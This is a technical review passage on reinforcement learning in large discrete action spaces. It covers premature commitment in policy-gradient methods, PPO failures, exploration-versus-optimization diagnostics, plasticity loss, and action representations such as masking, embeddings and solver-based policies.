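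They also proved that the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of not converging to the best arm on this bandit, whereas any baseline between 0.7 and 1 converges to it with probability 1 despite having higher variance. The minimum-variance baseline can be below 0.7, and then each draw of the middle arm makes that arm more likely. With a baseline of 0.85, the same draw makes it less likely. An agent can choose such a baseline only if it already knows roughly what rewards the two best arms give.

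With a low baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, good or bad, and soon does little else. Chung and colleagues call this *committal behaviour*. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat most of its recent actions, which keeps the policy's entropy up and slows convergence.

The same pattern appeared in a 10×10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Under the natural gradient, policies trained with low baselines lost entropy sooner and often got stuck, and with the lowest baseline the agent ended up reaching no goal. The pattern was weaker under the ordinary policy gradient. The baseline made little difference until the researchers rescaled the perturbations to increase its effect, and then policies trained with higher baselines kept more entropy but earned less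 reward.

Chung and colleagues proved that breaking this loop helps. In their method, a separate distribution chooses the actions, giving each at least probability $\epsilon_t$ at step $t$, and the updates correct for the difference between this distribution and the policy. The natural gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided that $\epsilon_t$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. This supports the view that the loop causes the failure, but it doesn't solve the problem in large action spaces, because with $10^{24}$ joint actions, no distribution can give each of them more than a $10^{-24}$ chance.

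### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned committal behaviour into a number. Suppose that the agent takes the same action $a$ at every step, whatever its probability, and updates its policy each time. The *committal rate* measures how quickly the probability left for all other actions vanishes:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\alpha \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}.$$

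The rate is 1 if the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, infinite if it shrinks exponentially, and 0 if it never approaches zero.

An algorithm can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The committal rate measures how fast the probability of trying anything else shrinks while the agent keeps choosing the same action. At a rate of 1, that probability is $1/t$ at step $t$. The expected number of times the agent tries something else is then $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit, so the agent eventually tries another action. At a rate of 2, the probability is $1/t^2$ and the sum is about 1.64, so there is a real chance that the agent never tries anything else again.

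The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update contains the factor $1-\pi(a_t)$, so each update shrinks as the action's probability nears 1. The natural gradient lacks that factor and has an infinite rate. Its speed helps when gradients are exact, but it can make an agent that learns from samples permanently certain of a bad action.

A low committal rate is not enough for success, since an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of 0. Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off for a broad class of algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to at least one worse action. Such an algorithm can either be certain to reach the best action, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster with some chance of ending on the wrong action. Extra information that separates the best action from the rest would remove the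 conflict, as the baseline between 0.7 and 1 did. The analysis assumes noiseless rewards.

They use the trade-off to explain why the same algorithm with the same settings succeeds under one random seed and fails under another. The explanation extends to PPO and other practical relatives of the natural gradient. The trade-off is also a reason to run several copies and keep the best. If each run fails 22% of the time, as in the worst case of the two-armed bandit, five independent runs all fail only about once in 2,000. Extra runs help much less when each run has a negligible chance of success, as in the task with ten sub-actions.

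Most practical agents subtract an estimate of the value from the reward, which helps prevent lock-in. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization (2023)* proves that the natural gradient with the true value as its baseline reaches the best arm with probability 1. The baseline works because an agent that almost always takes one action has a value close to that action's reward. The difference is nearly zero, so repeating the action adds almost nothing to the action's score. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. When rewards are noisy, the proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks with the probability of the action taken. The theorem does not cover deep agents, which learn their value estimates from the same samples as the policy.

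### PPO with a hundred actions

PPO can commit too soon to a mediocre action, even though it removes the incentive to move the policy far in any one round of training. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) demonstrates this on a simple problem with 100 actions. Of these, 50 give a reward of 0, 49 give 0.5 and one gives 1, all with a little noise. In each round, the agent takes 512 samples and goes over them ten times in minibatches of 32. Standard PPO, with clipping, got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs.

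Lowering the learning rate helped only partly. At a hundredth of the original rate, 15% of the runs still failed. The remedy that worked was to replace clipping with a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t\big] - \beta \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

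Hsu and colleagues call this version the reverse KL penalty, because the original PPO paper tested the divergence with the two policies swapped. PPO with the reverse KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs.

The proposed explanation is that clipping raises the probability of mediocre actions by the full 20% whenever the data contain them but not the best action. After several rounds, the policy rarely samples the best action, so the next batches raise the mediocre ones again. This may start in the minibatches. With 100 actions, a uniform policy would choose the best one about five times in 512 samples, but 72% of the minibatches of 32 would not contain it. With ten actions, only about 3% would lack it, which fits the finding that failures became more common as the number of actions grew from 10 to 100.

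Clipping also discards information about the size of each action's advantage. Under the uniform starting policy the average reward is 0.255, so the best action has an advantage of about 0.75 and the mediocre ones about 0.25. With clipping, the incentive to raise an action's probability stops after a 20% increase for both kinds. The KL objective is maximized when each new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{\hat A/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of the best action's probability to each mediocre one's would grow by a factor of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ per round.

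No penalty can help with an action that the agent never samples. With 1,000 actions, the KL version succeeded in about 30% of runs and clipping in fewer than 10%. A uniform policy would sample the best action at least once in its first 512 samples only 40% of the time. A policy with a separate output for every joint action faces this problem with just three sub-actions of ten options each, since they combine into 1,000 joint actions. Larger batches solve it when there is only one state, but Hsu and colleagues point out that covering every action in every state would take a batch as large as the number of states times the number of actions. They also note that the problem had gone unnoticed because the Atari games then used as benchmarks have between 3 and 18 actions.

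### What the convergence proofs guarantee

The failures above come from the natural gradient and from PPO. The ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, the highest that still allows success with probability 1. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that it does reach the best arm with probability 1, using a constant learning rate and no baseline, as long as no two arms have the same average reward. Two properties of the softmax make this work. The noise in the updates fades as the policy nears certainty, so it does not keep the policy from settling. And no arm's probability falls faster than about $1/t$, so the agent tries every arm infinitely often.

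An earlier convergence proof required a very small learning rate, $\Delta^2/(40K^{3/2}R^3)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two arms' average rewards, $K$ is the number of arms and $R$ is the largest possible reward. *Small steps no more (2025)* proves convergence with probability 1 for any constant learning rate.

These guarantees are about unlimited time. *Small steps no more* also reports a four-armed simulation in which the earlier formula would limit the learning rate to about 0.00007. At rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million steps, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 and three of the ten at 1,000 were still far from the best arm. One run at 100 recovered after a long standstill, so these policies were on plateaus, not at local optima. The paper does not establish why larger learning rates produce longer plateaus.

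Mei and colleagues proved that an agent can take a long time to learn the best arm even at a small learning rate. On some problems, its expected reward stays below the best arm's by at least 90% of the gap between the top two arms, for a time inversely proportional to the best arm's starting probability. If that probability is $10^{-10}$, the time is on the order of ten billion steps. In their test with ten arms, where the best arm started with a probability of 2% or 3%, the agent went through long plateaus before finding it. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline made this worse. The agent had mostly been taking a mediocre arm, so the baseline was close to that arm's reward, and a rare draw of the best arm raised its probability only slightly.

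Later work measures performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best arm. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp learning-rate threshold for two arms, proportional to the gap between their mean rewards. Below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of time. Above it, regret can grow as a power of time on some problems.

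The problem gets worse with more arms. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) examines two nearly equal good arms among many bad ones. As the bad arms lose probability, both good arms gain it, but chance puts one ahead. By the time the bad arms have almost no probability left, the leader has nearly all of it, and about half the time the leader is the worse of the two good arms. Unless the learning rate is as small as the square of the gap between the good arms, the agent keeps losing reward at a steady rate for a very long time. The analysis treats time as continuous, an approximation that Lattimore believes is accurate but has not proved to be.

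With a small enough learning rate $\eta$, Lattimore's upper bound on the regret over $n$ steps is proportional to $k \log k \log n/\eta$ for $k$ arms. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits (2026)* extends the bound to ordinary discrete steps and calls the required learning rate "disappointing". *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits (2026)* gives a different condition on the learning rate, a threshold proportional to $1/k$. Neither result helps with $10^{24}$ joint actions, because the threshold becomes tiny and Lattimore's bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has taken more steps than there are arms.

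If only one of $K$ arms gives a reward and the others look alike, any method, not just a policy gradient, has to try about half of the arms on average before finding it. To find it faster, an agent must use something that joint actions have in common, so that trying one gives information about others.

Neural networks do this by sharing weights, but neither the proofs for sampled gradients nor those for exact gradients cover them. *Small steps no more* lists as open both the case of many states and the case of function approximation, in which the policy has no separate score for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation (2025)* goes further, proving convergence for any constant learning rate when the scores are linear in a set of features that meet certain conditions. The earlier bandit proofs don't cover independent heads,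 which can get stuck even when the gradient is exact, because those proofs assume a separate score for each joint action.

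## Is the agent failing to find good actions, or failing to learn from them?

The learning curve does not show why an agent's reward has stopped rising. The agent may never have sampled anything better, as with the policy that gets ten sub-actions right once in ten billion tries. Or it may have sampled much better joint actions many times without its policy learning to favour them. More exploration helps an agent that has found nothing good, but may do little for one that cannot learn from the good actions it has already found.

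### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposed comparing an agent's learned policy with the best episodes from its own training. A wrapper around the code records the return of every training episode, meaning one complete game or attempt. The average return of the learned policy is then subtracted from the average return of the best 5% of episodes. A large difference suggests a failure of learning, because the agent has often done much better than it does now. A small difference suggests a failure of exploration, because the agent has found little that its policy does not already do.

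The best 5% can come from the whole of training or only from recent episodes. The recent version is fairer, because an agent cannot learn from data it has thrown away. To average over different games, Berseth scales the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{policy}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{start}}},$$

where $V_{\text{start}}$ is the return of the starting policy. An agent that started at 100, now earns 400 and averages 1,000 in its best episodes has a gap of 600/900, or 0.67.

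Berseth tested PPO and DQN (deep Q-network). DQN estimates the return from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. The tasks included Atari games, simplified versions of them, the survival game Craftax and simulated robots, with four runs per setting.

The agents' best experience was two to three times better than their learned policies. On five Atari games that stand in for the full set, the gap was about 0.68, so the policies had covered only about a third of the distance from their starting scores to their best episodes. There was almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that current algorithms easily learn to control. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, the policy's return stayed near zero although the agent had produced many high-scoring episodes. (Berseth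 attributes this run to DQN in the text and to PPO in the plot's label.) Berseth had expected DQN to learn well from recent good episodes, since its buffer still held them, but the gap measured against recent episodes was about as large as the gap measured against all episodes, and more training did not close it.

Berseth then added random network distillation (RND), a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RND raised the returns of both algorithms but also widened the gap, and Berseth concludes that part of the benefit of better exploration is lost because the networks cannot learn well enough from the experience it produces. However, these comparisons use the unscaled difference in return. If an agent's average return and its best returns both double, the difference doubles too, even though the policy still earns the same fraction of its best returns.

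Larger networks had a similar effect. On two Atari games, replacing a three-layer network with the 18-layer ResNet-18 led to better episodes and a wider gap. On HalfCheetah, the gap grew as Berseth raised the number of layers from 4 to 256.

### When the best episodes are luck

The test can be misleading when the environment is random. Suppose a policy's returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and all of that variation comes from the environment. The best 5% of its episodes then average about 203, roughly twice the policy's mean, but the agent has nothing to learn from them because they were only lucky. Averaging the top 5% still exaggerates the gap less than taking the single best episode, which would be about 290 in a run of 10,000 episodes.

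Berseth's stronger answer is to run the test in deterministic environments, where the agent can reproduce any score exactly by replaying the recorded actions. The best single episode still beat the top 5%, which beat the learned policy, so luck in the environment cannot explain the whole gap.

Some of the gap comes from the agent's own randomness. DQN sometimes takes a random action to explore, and on the simplified version of Breakout these actions led it away from good trajectories. When Berseth switched them off, the policy came close to the average of its best 5% of episodes, so in that game the agent had learned most of the good behavior it had found. But switching off PPO's randomness on HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge made the results worse.

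A large gap can also have a cause outside the network. PPO discards each batch of data after a few passes, so a rare success contributes to only a handful of updates.

A small gap between an agent's best and average returns doesn't show that it explored enough. If reward requires all ten sub-actions to be right, an agent that never manages this earns zero in every episode, so its best and average returns are equal. The gap is also small for an agent at a local optimum, where independent heads have settled on a mediocre joint action. Berseth checks that average returns rise during training, which rules out an agent that learns nothing, but not one that has converged prematurely.

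### Fresh networks and old data

A more direct way to test the network is to replace it and keep the data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. With nine network updates per simulator step, the agent performed poorly. They then started a new agent with the same settings and gave it the failed agent's data as its initial buffer. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the failed agent already had adequate data that its network could not use.

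*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In an extreme demonstration, the researchers let an agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, and on many tasks it then exceeds its previous level. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656. Emptying the buffer as well hurt performance badly. PPO has no replay buffer, so the remedy does not directly apply to it.

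According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explanations have since shifted from early overfitting towards measurable causes inside the network, such as neurons that have stopped responding or weights that have grown too large. The broader term is *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to fit new targets after earlier training. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to it because the states an agent visits and the returns it should predict keep changing as its policy changes.

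In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity during training by adding random offsets to a network's current predictions, training it briefly on these new targets, and recording what fraction of the error disappeared. They trained SAC on three simulated robots with added noise. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as the robots' observations became noisier. But in the hardest settings, the main problem was diverging value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

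### When too little exploration damages learning

The two kinds of failure can also cause each other. For continuous actions, such as the force applied at a robot's joint, PPO usually samples from a bell curve whose standard deviation, $\sigma$, sets how much the agent explores. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that as $\sigma$ shrinks, the size of PPO's gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$, and the sharpest curvature of its objective in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. In training runs on a simulated robot arm, both grew at close to these rates. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about ten times larger and the curvature about a hundred times sharper, so a learning rate that was safe at the start can wreck the policy later.

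Grieco and colleagues then reran Slippery Ant, a standard test of plasticity, with 100 random seeds. In this test, a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes every two million steps. Standard PPO's performance eventually collapses, but a version with tuned optimizer settings and a penalty on large weights avoids this. They found that the penalty also kept $\sigma$ from collapsing. When they made $\sigma$ follow the same course in standard PPO without the penalty, it performed about as well as the version with the penalty.

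Lowering the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ also prevented the collapse, but the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000. Safe step sizes therefore do not make up for lost exploration. These results apply to Gaussian policies on continuous control tasks. A policy that chooses among discrete orders has no $\sigma$, and Grieco and colleagues leave the role of entropy in other methods to future work.

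### Collapsing representations in PPO

PPO can also fail on tasks that never change. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained it on six Atari games and four simulated robots. They tracked the *rank* of the network's *representation*, the outputs of its last hidden layer. The rank is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the representation's variation. A low rank means the network describes many different states in nearly the same way.

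The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot set-ups (four robots, each with two types of neuron). More passes over each batch of data sped up the decline. In three games and three robot tasks, the policy's performance also eventually collapsed, and it lost so much of its ability to fit new targets that it could not recover.

Entropy does not reveal a collapse. Afterward, most neurons in the last hidden layer output the same value in every state, so the policy chooses almost at random regardless of the state. Its entropy is therefore high, which looks like healthy exploration on a chart.

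PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such sudden changes, but it applies to each sampled state and action separately. Moalla and colleagues explain the failure with a network that has only one working neuron left. Suppose that neuron outputs 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$, and that the policy chooses between two actions, each with probability 0.5. Updates on $x$ can raise the first action's probability there to 0.6, where clipping removes the incentive to go further. Because both states share weights, the same updates also raise that action's probability in $y$ to about 0.77, which is 1.54 times its old value and past the clipping limit of 1.2. If the neuron's outputs in the two states have opposite signs, raising the probability in one state lowers it in the other.

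In the experiments too, probabilities moved furthest past the limit when the rank was very low. Moalla and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes to the inputs of the last hidden layer's neurons during each round of updates. This raised the rank, kept the policy closer to the clipping limits, and removed the collapse in the two Atari games where it had been most severe.

Sharing a network between the policy and the value estimate helped in two games with frequent rewards and hurt in Gravitar, where rewards are rare. When the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in one of the games with frequent rewards, sharing hurt there too. Their networks were small and had no normalization layers, so the results may not extend to large modern models. They say that the link between representation and clipping holds mainly near the collapse. *Mind the Phase* (2026), on walking robots, also warns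 that clipping limits how far the action probabilities move but does not stop the representation from drifting.

### The quality of the gradient

Even a healthy network learns slowly if its updates point in poor directions. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary gradient estimates, made from about 2,000 state-action pairs, with a near-exact gradient made from ten million. It measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on harder tasks and later in training, yet the agents kept improving.

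The value network, which should reduce this noise, made predictions that were off from the true returns by about 50% on one robot task. Using it as a baseline reduced the variance only a little, but agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give a formula for how similarity depends on batch size. For a batch of $B$ complete attempts, the expected similarity is approximately

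$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and $\nu$ is the *noise scale*, the variance of a single attempt's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. They checked the formula on two simulated control tasks against a reference gradient from about two million attempts. GRPO replaces the value network with a comparison among several attempts from the same start. Its noise scale on HalfCheetah rose from 144 with 5 actions per attempt to 4,032 with 200. At 4,032, an unbiased estimate has an expected similarity of 0.125 from 64 attempts and about 0.97 from 65,536.

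On HalfCheetah, PPO's value network usually lowered the noise scale, but it also always lowered $c$. PPO therefore tended to do better with small batches, while GRPO matched or outperformed it in 15 of 18 control comparisons at the largest batch sizes tested.

The noise scale also links gradient quality to the problem of finding good actions. If only one joint action earns a reward, and the agent picks it with probability $p$, the noise scale without a baseline is $(1-p)/p$. For the task with ten sub-actions, that is about ten billion, and a better network would not help until the agent first succeeds.

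## Does it help to change how the action is represented?

Changing the representation often helps if the designer knows something about the actions. An agent that succeeds once in ten billion tries can succeed more often if the new representation removes useless choices or lets it learn about many similar joint actions from one try. The designer's knowledge may be the rules of the game, a meaningful distance between actions, a formal list of constraints or a record of past behaviour.

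### Masking illegal actions

In many games, most joint actions are illegal in any given state. A *mask* removes them from the policy by replacing their scores with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, just before the softmax. For example, if four actions have equal scores, the softmax gives each a probability of 1/4. If one is masked, its probability drops to almost zero and the other three get about 1/3 each.

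Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the update with masking is still a correct policy gradient, that of the masked policy. This holds because the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. If the agent takes the first of the four actions and receives a return of 1, the scores change in proportion to 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the illegal action's score stays the same.

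They tested masking in μRTS, on a simple task in which one worker harvests resources. The agent earns 1 for collecting a resource and 1 for bringing it to the base. Two of the eight parts of its action, the acting unit and the attack target, are map cells, so the number of combinations grows with the square of the map's area. A PPO agent with a separate head for each part trained for 500,000 steps. The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty for each illegal action, and they tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The table shows average returns over four runs for masking and for the best of the four penalties on each map.

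| Map | Joint actions | Return, best penalty | Return, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2.4 million | 40 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 92 million | 0.5 | 40 |
| 16×16 | 604 million | 1 | 40 |
| 24×24 | 3.1 billion | 0.5 | 40 |

The agent usually has only two units to command, so a random choice of cell finds one of them one time in 8 on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. With the mask, agents received their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map. On the 10×10 map, agents with penalties took between 1.6% and 3.4% of the training time to receive theirs, and then did not go on to improve. By the end, most agents with a nonzero penalty had learned not to give orders to empty cells but had not learned to harvest, which left them with a safe policy that earned almost nothing.

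The mask covered only the acting unit and the attack target. This was enough, even though the agents could still choose invalid values for other parts of the action. But the gradient has to account for the mask. When Huang and Ontañón sampled from the masked policy but computed the gradient from the unmasked one, the policy changed far more between updates, and agents on the largest map needed 49% of the training time to solve the task instead of 18%. Switching off the mask after training cut the return on the two largest maps to about 17.

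Masks also help on problems defined on graphs. In *Projecting Latent RL Actions*, Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026) scored agents on problems they had not trained on, from 0 to 1, where 1 is roughly the best solution found by a long heuristic search. In setting link weights in a computer network, a softmax policy trained on one of the smallest networks scored 0.08 without a mask and 0.86 with one. In finding the shortest round trip, the mask raised the score from 0 to 0.50, still well short of a good tour.

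Masking removes illegal actions but does not distinguish good legal actions from bad ones. In Diplomacy, the 26 orders per unit are already the valid ones, so masking leaves all $10^{24}$ joint actions of a large army available. Masking each head separately also cannot exclude combinations of choices that are legal individually but illegal together.

### Choosing one part at a time

When an action consists of several picks, the designer can make each pick a separate step. Song, Jang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that select $K$ of $N$ items and give each selected item one of $C$ commands, in *Solving Continual Combinatorial Selection via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Choosing everything at once means comparing $\binom{N}{K}C^K$ joint actions, or about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ with 50 items, six picks and five commands. Picking one item and its command at a time requires at most 250 comparisons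 per pick, or 1,500 in total. The environment changes state and gives a reward only after the last pick, so the best policy is the same in both versions.

Picking items one at a time greatly increases the number of states, since every partial selection becomes a state. Song and colleagues reduce this number by using symmetry. The order of the items already picked does not matter, and relabelling the remaining items should only relabel the network's outputs. They build this symmetry into the network by sharing weights across items, so the number of weights no longer depends on the number of items.

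The agent estimates the return from each pick, as DQN does. In one test it selected and moved six of 50 or 200 drifting circles, earning more for larger circles that did not overlap. In another it commanded some of ten predators chasing four prey. In most settings it did better than agents that chose each item's command independently, selected items at random or looked only at the immediate reward. A network trained with 50 circles also worked with 200, scoring 3% higher than one trained with 200.

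Part of this benefit comes from the shared weights making it easier to process a long list of interchangeable items, which is a separate problem from having many actions. A standard DQN did poorly at picking a single circle from 20 or 50, even though 50 is a small number of actions.

Decomposition also barely improves the odds of finding a rare combination, because the agent still has to make every correct pick in one attempt. The reward arrives only at the end, so the agent must also work out which picks led to it.

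### Looking up the nearest action

Another approach represents each action by an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, so that similar actions lie close together. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues called their version the Wolpertinger architecture. Its policy network, or *actor*, outputs a point in the embedding space, called a *proto-action*, which usually matches no real action. A lookup then finds the $k$ real actions nearest to that point. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return of each, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Training moves the proto-action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

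The method does not need a separate output for each action, and what the agent learns about one action generalizes to actions with nearby embeddings. It assumes that useful embeddings are available and that a table of all actions fits in memory.

How many neighbours the critic should check depends on how often a neighbour is bad. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each nearby action is bad with probability $p$ and worth $c$ less than the proto-action, and otherwise has a value spread evenly within $b$ of it. The best of the $k$ candidates then falls short of the highest possible value by an average of

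$$p^k(c-b) + \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, the shortfall is 3.5 with one candidate, 0.37 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred, so most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. The calculation assumes the candidates' values are independent and covers only actions near the proto-action.

The number of neighbours an agent had to check depended on the task. One was enough for balancing a pole with a million possible forces and for a grid task with a million 20-step paths. On the grid, checking one neighbour made training up to 1,250 times faster than checking every path. In a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items, where some states call for an item that is rarely right elsewhere, an agent that checked one neighbour failed to learn. Agents that checked 1% of the items or more did learn, and the 1% agent trained about 15 times faster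 than one that checked every item.

The recommender agents also chose their random exploratory actions from a list of likely good items that the simulator provided. When they explored uniformly instead, performance on the larger versions was typically half as good. The embedding made a large set of actions manageable but did not by itself guide exploration.

Terranova and colleagues applied the idea to seven graph problems. They learned the embeddings from the graphs before training the policy, and used only the nearest action. On four practical tasks in networking and security, their agent usually matched or beat a masked softmax policy, though its lead was often only a few hundredths. It chose actions up to 6.41 times faster than a method that scores every legal action separately. On round-trip problems, however, the slower method scored 0.79 to 0.99, while the nearest-action agent scored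 0.60 to 0.78.

### Searching a neighbourhood

A table of all actions becomes impossible beyond some millions of entries. Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces*, avoid it by generating neighbours on demand. Their method, DNC, is meant for actions that lie on a regular grid, such as how many units of each product to reorder. It has three steps:

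1. The actor outputs one continuous number per part of the action, and the program rounds each to the nearest grid value.
2. The program changes one part at a time, up or down by as many as $d$ grid steps, which gives $2Nd$ neighbours for an action with $N$ parts. With 20 products and $d = 5$, that is 200 neighbours.
3. The critic scores the neighbours, and the search moves to a promising one and repeats. It uses *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate early on so that the search does not stop at the first small peak.

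Akkerman and colleagues tested DNC on a maze, joint reordering of stock and job scheduling, with up to $10^{73}$ actions. It matched or beat the Wolpertinger architecture, plain rounding, learned embeddings and an ordinary actor-critic agent. DNC assumes that actions close together on the grid have similar values, which is plausible for stock levels, where ordering one more unit rarely changes much.

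Changing one part of the action at a time can also get stuck at a local optimum. In the two-part problem that trapped independent heads at BB, changing either part alone creates a mismatch that earns zero reward, so a purely greedy search would stop there too. Simulated annealing may reach AA by temporarily accepting a mismatch.

*Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) presents Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning (DGRL), which changes all parts of the action at once. DGRL samples typically 10 to 100 candidates from a cube around the proto-action, choosing each part independently and favouring values close to the centre. The critic then scores the candidates. During training, the agent samples among them by rank, and after training it takes the highest-scoring one.

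DGRL also replaces the usual actor update. It adds random noise to the proto-action, rounds the results to 40 further candidates, and averages them with weights that rise steeply with the critic's scores. The actor then learns to output that average by supervised learning. Because the target always comes from 40 candidates, the noise in the update does not grow with the number of joint actions. However, two equally good candidates on opposite sides of the proto-action average to a point between them that may be bad.

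The cube contains AA when the search starts from BB, but in large problems the samples cover it very thinly. Suppose an action has 20 parts, the cube extends one step each way, and the proto-action lies exactly on a grid point. The sampling rule keeps each part unchanged with probability 0.5 and moves it one step up or down with probability 0.25 each. The chance of drawing a candidate that changes two particular parts in the right directions and leaves the other 18 alone is then about one in four million. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the samples cannot cover the cube and rely on the updates to move its centre.

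The experiments covered twelve versions of four tasks (a maze, film recommendations, job scheduling and stock reordering), with up to $10^{36}$ actions and ten runs each. DGRL beat DNC by up to 66% on mazes and by 147% on the larger recommendation task. Much of that advantage came from tasks that lack the ordering DNC assumes, because films have no natural order and the researchers shuffled the controls in some mazes. In the mazes with ordered controls, where DNC did converge, it learned about as fast as DGRL. But DGRL took about 3 milliseconds per step at every size tested, while DNC slowed from 13 to 80 milliseconds as the number of parts grew from 5 to 50.

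### Passing scores to a solver

Routes, schedules and assignments must satisfy constraints that link their parts, and rounding a proto-action would usually break them. Operations researchers have long had programs called *solvers* that find the best legal combination when each element has a known score. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) surveys policies that use a solver as their last layer. The network reads the state and outputs one score per element, such as each road on a map. The solver then returns the legal joint action with the highest total score. The scores need not represent real distances or costs, because training adjusts them until the solver's answers earn a high reward.

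A solver guarantees legality and coordinates the parts, but it complicates learning. A small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen route exactly as it was, so the gradient through the solver is zero almost everywhere. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (2025) offers a way around this, known as SRL. It adds random noise $Z$ to the scores $\theta$ several times, calls the solver each time, and has a critic judge the resulting actions to form a target $\hat a$. The network then minimizes a *Fenchel–Young loss*, whose gradient with respect to the scores is

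$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\arg\max_{y}\,(\theta + \varepsilon Z)^{\top} y\Big] - \hat a.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is the solver's average answer under noise minus the target. A gradient descent step therefore raises the scores of elements that appear more often in the target than in the solver's answers. For a fixed target, the loss is convex in $\theta$, so any local minimum over the scores is also a global minimum. The loss may still have poor local minima as a function of the network's weights.

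SRL's trained policy is deterministic, so it gives one action per state. LSFLOW, the policy in *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Kong, Satish and colleagues, 2026), instead draws a random vector of costs $c$, and a solver returns the legal action $a$ with the lowest total cost, $c^{\top}a$. Doubling every cost doesn't change which action the solver returns, so only the direction of $c$ matters and the policy can draw it from the surface of a sphere. To draw $c$, a network starts from a random point on the sphere and moves it step by step, a technique called flow matching.

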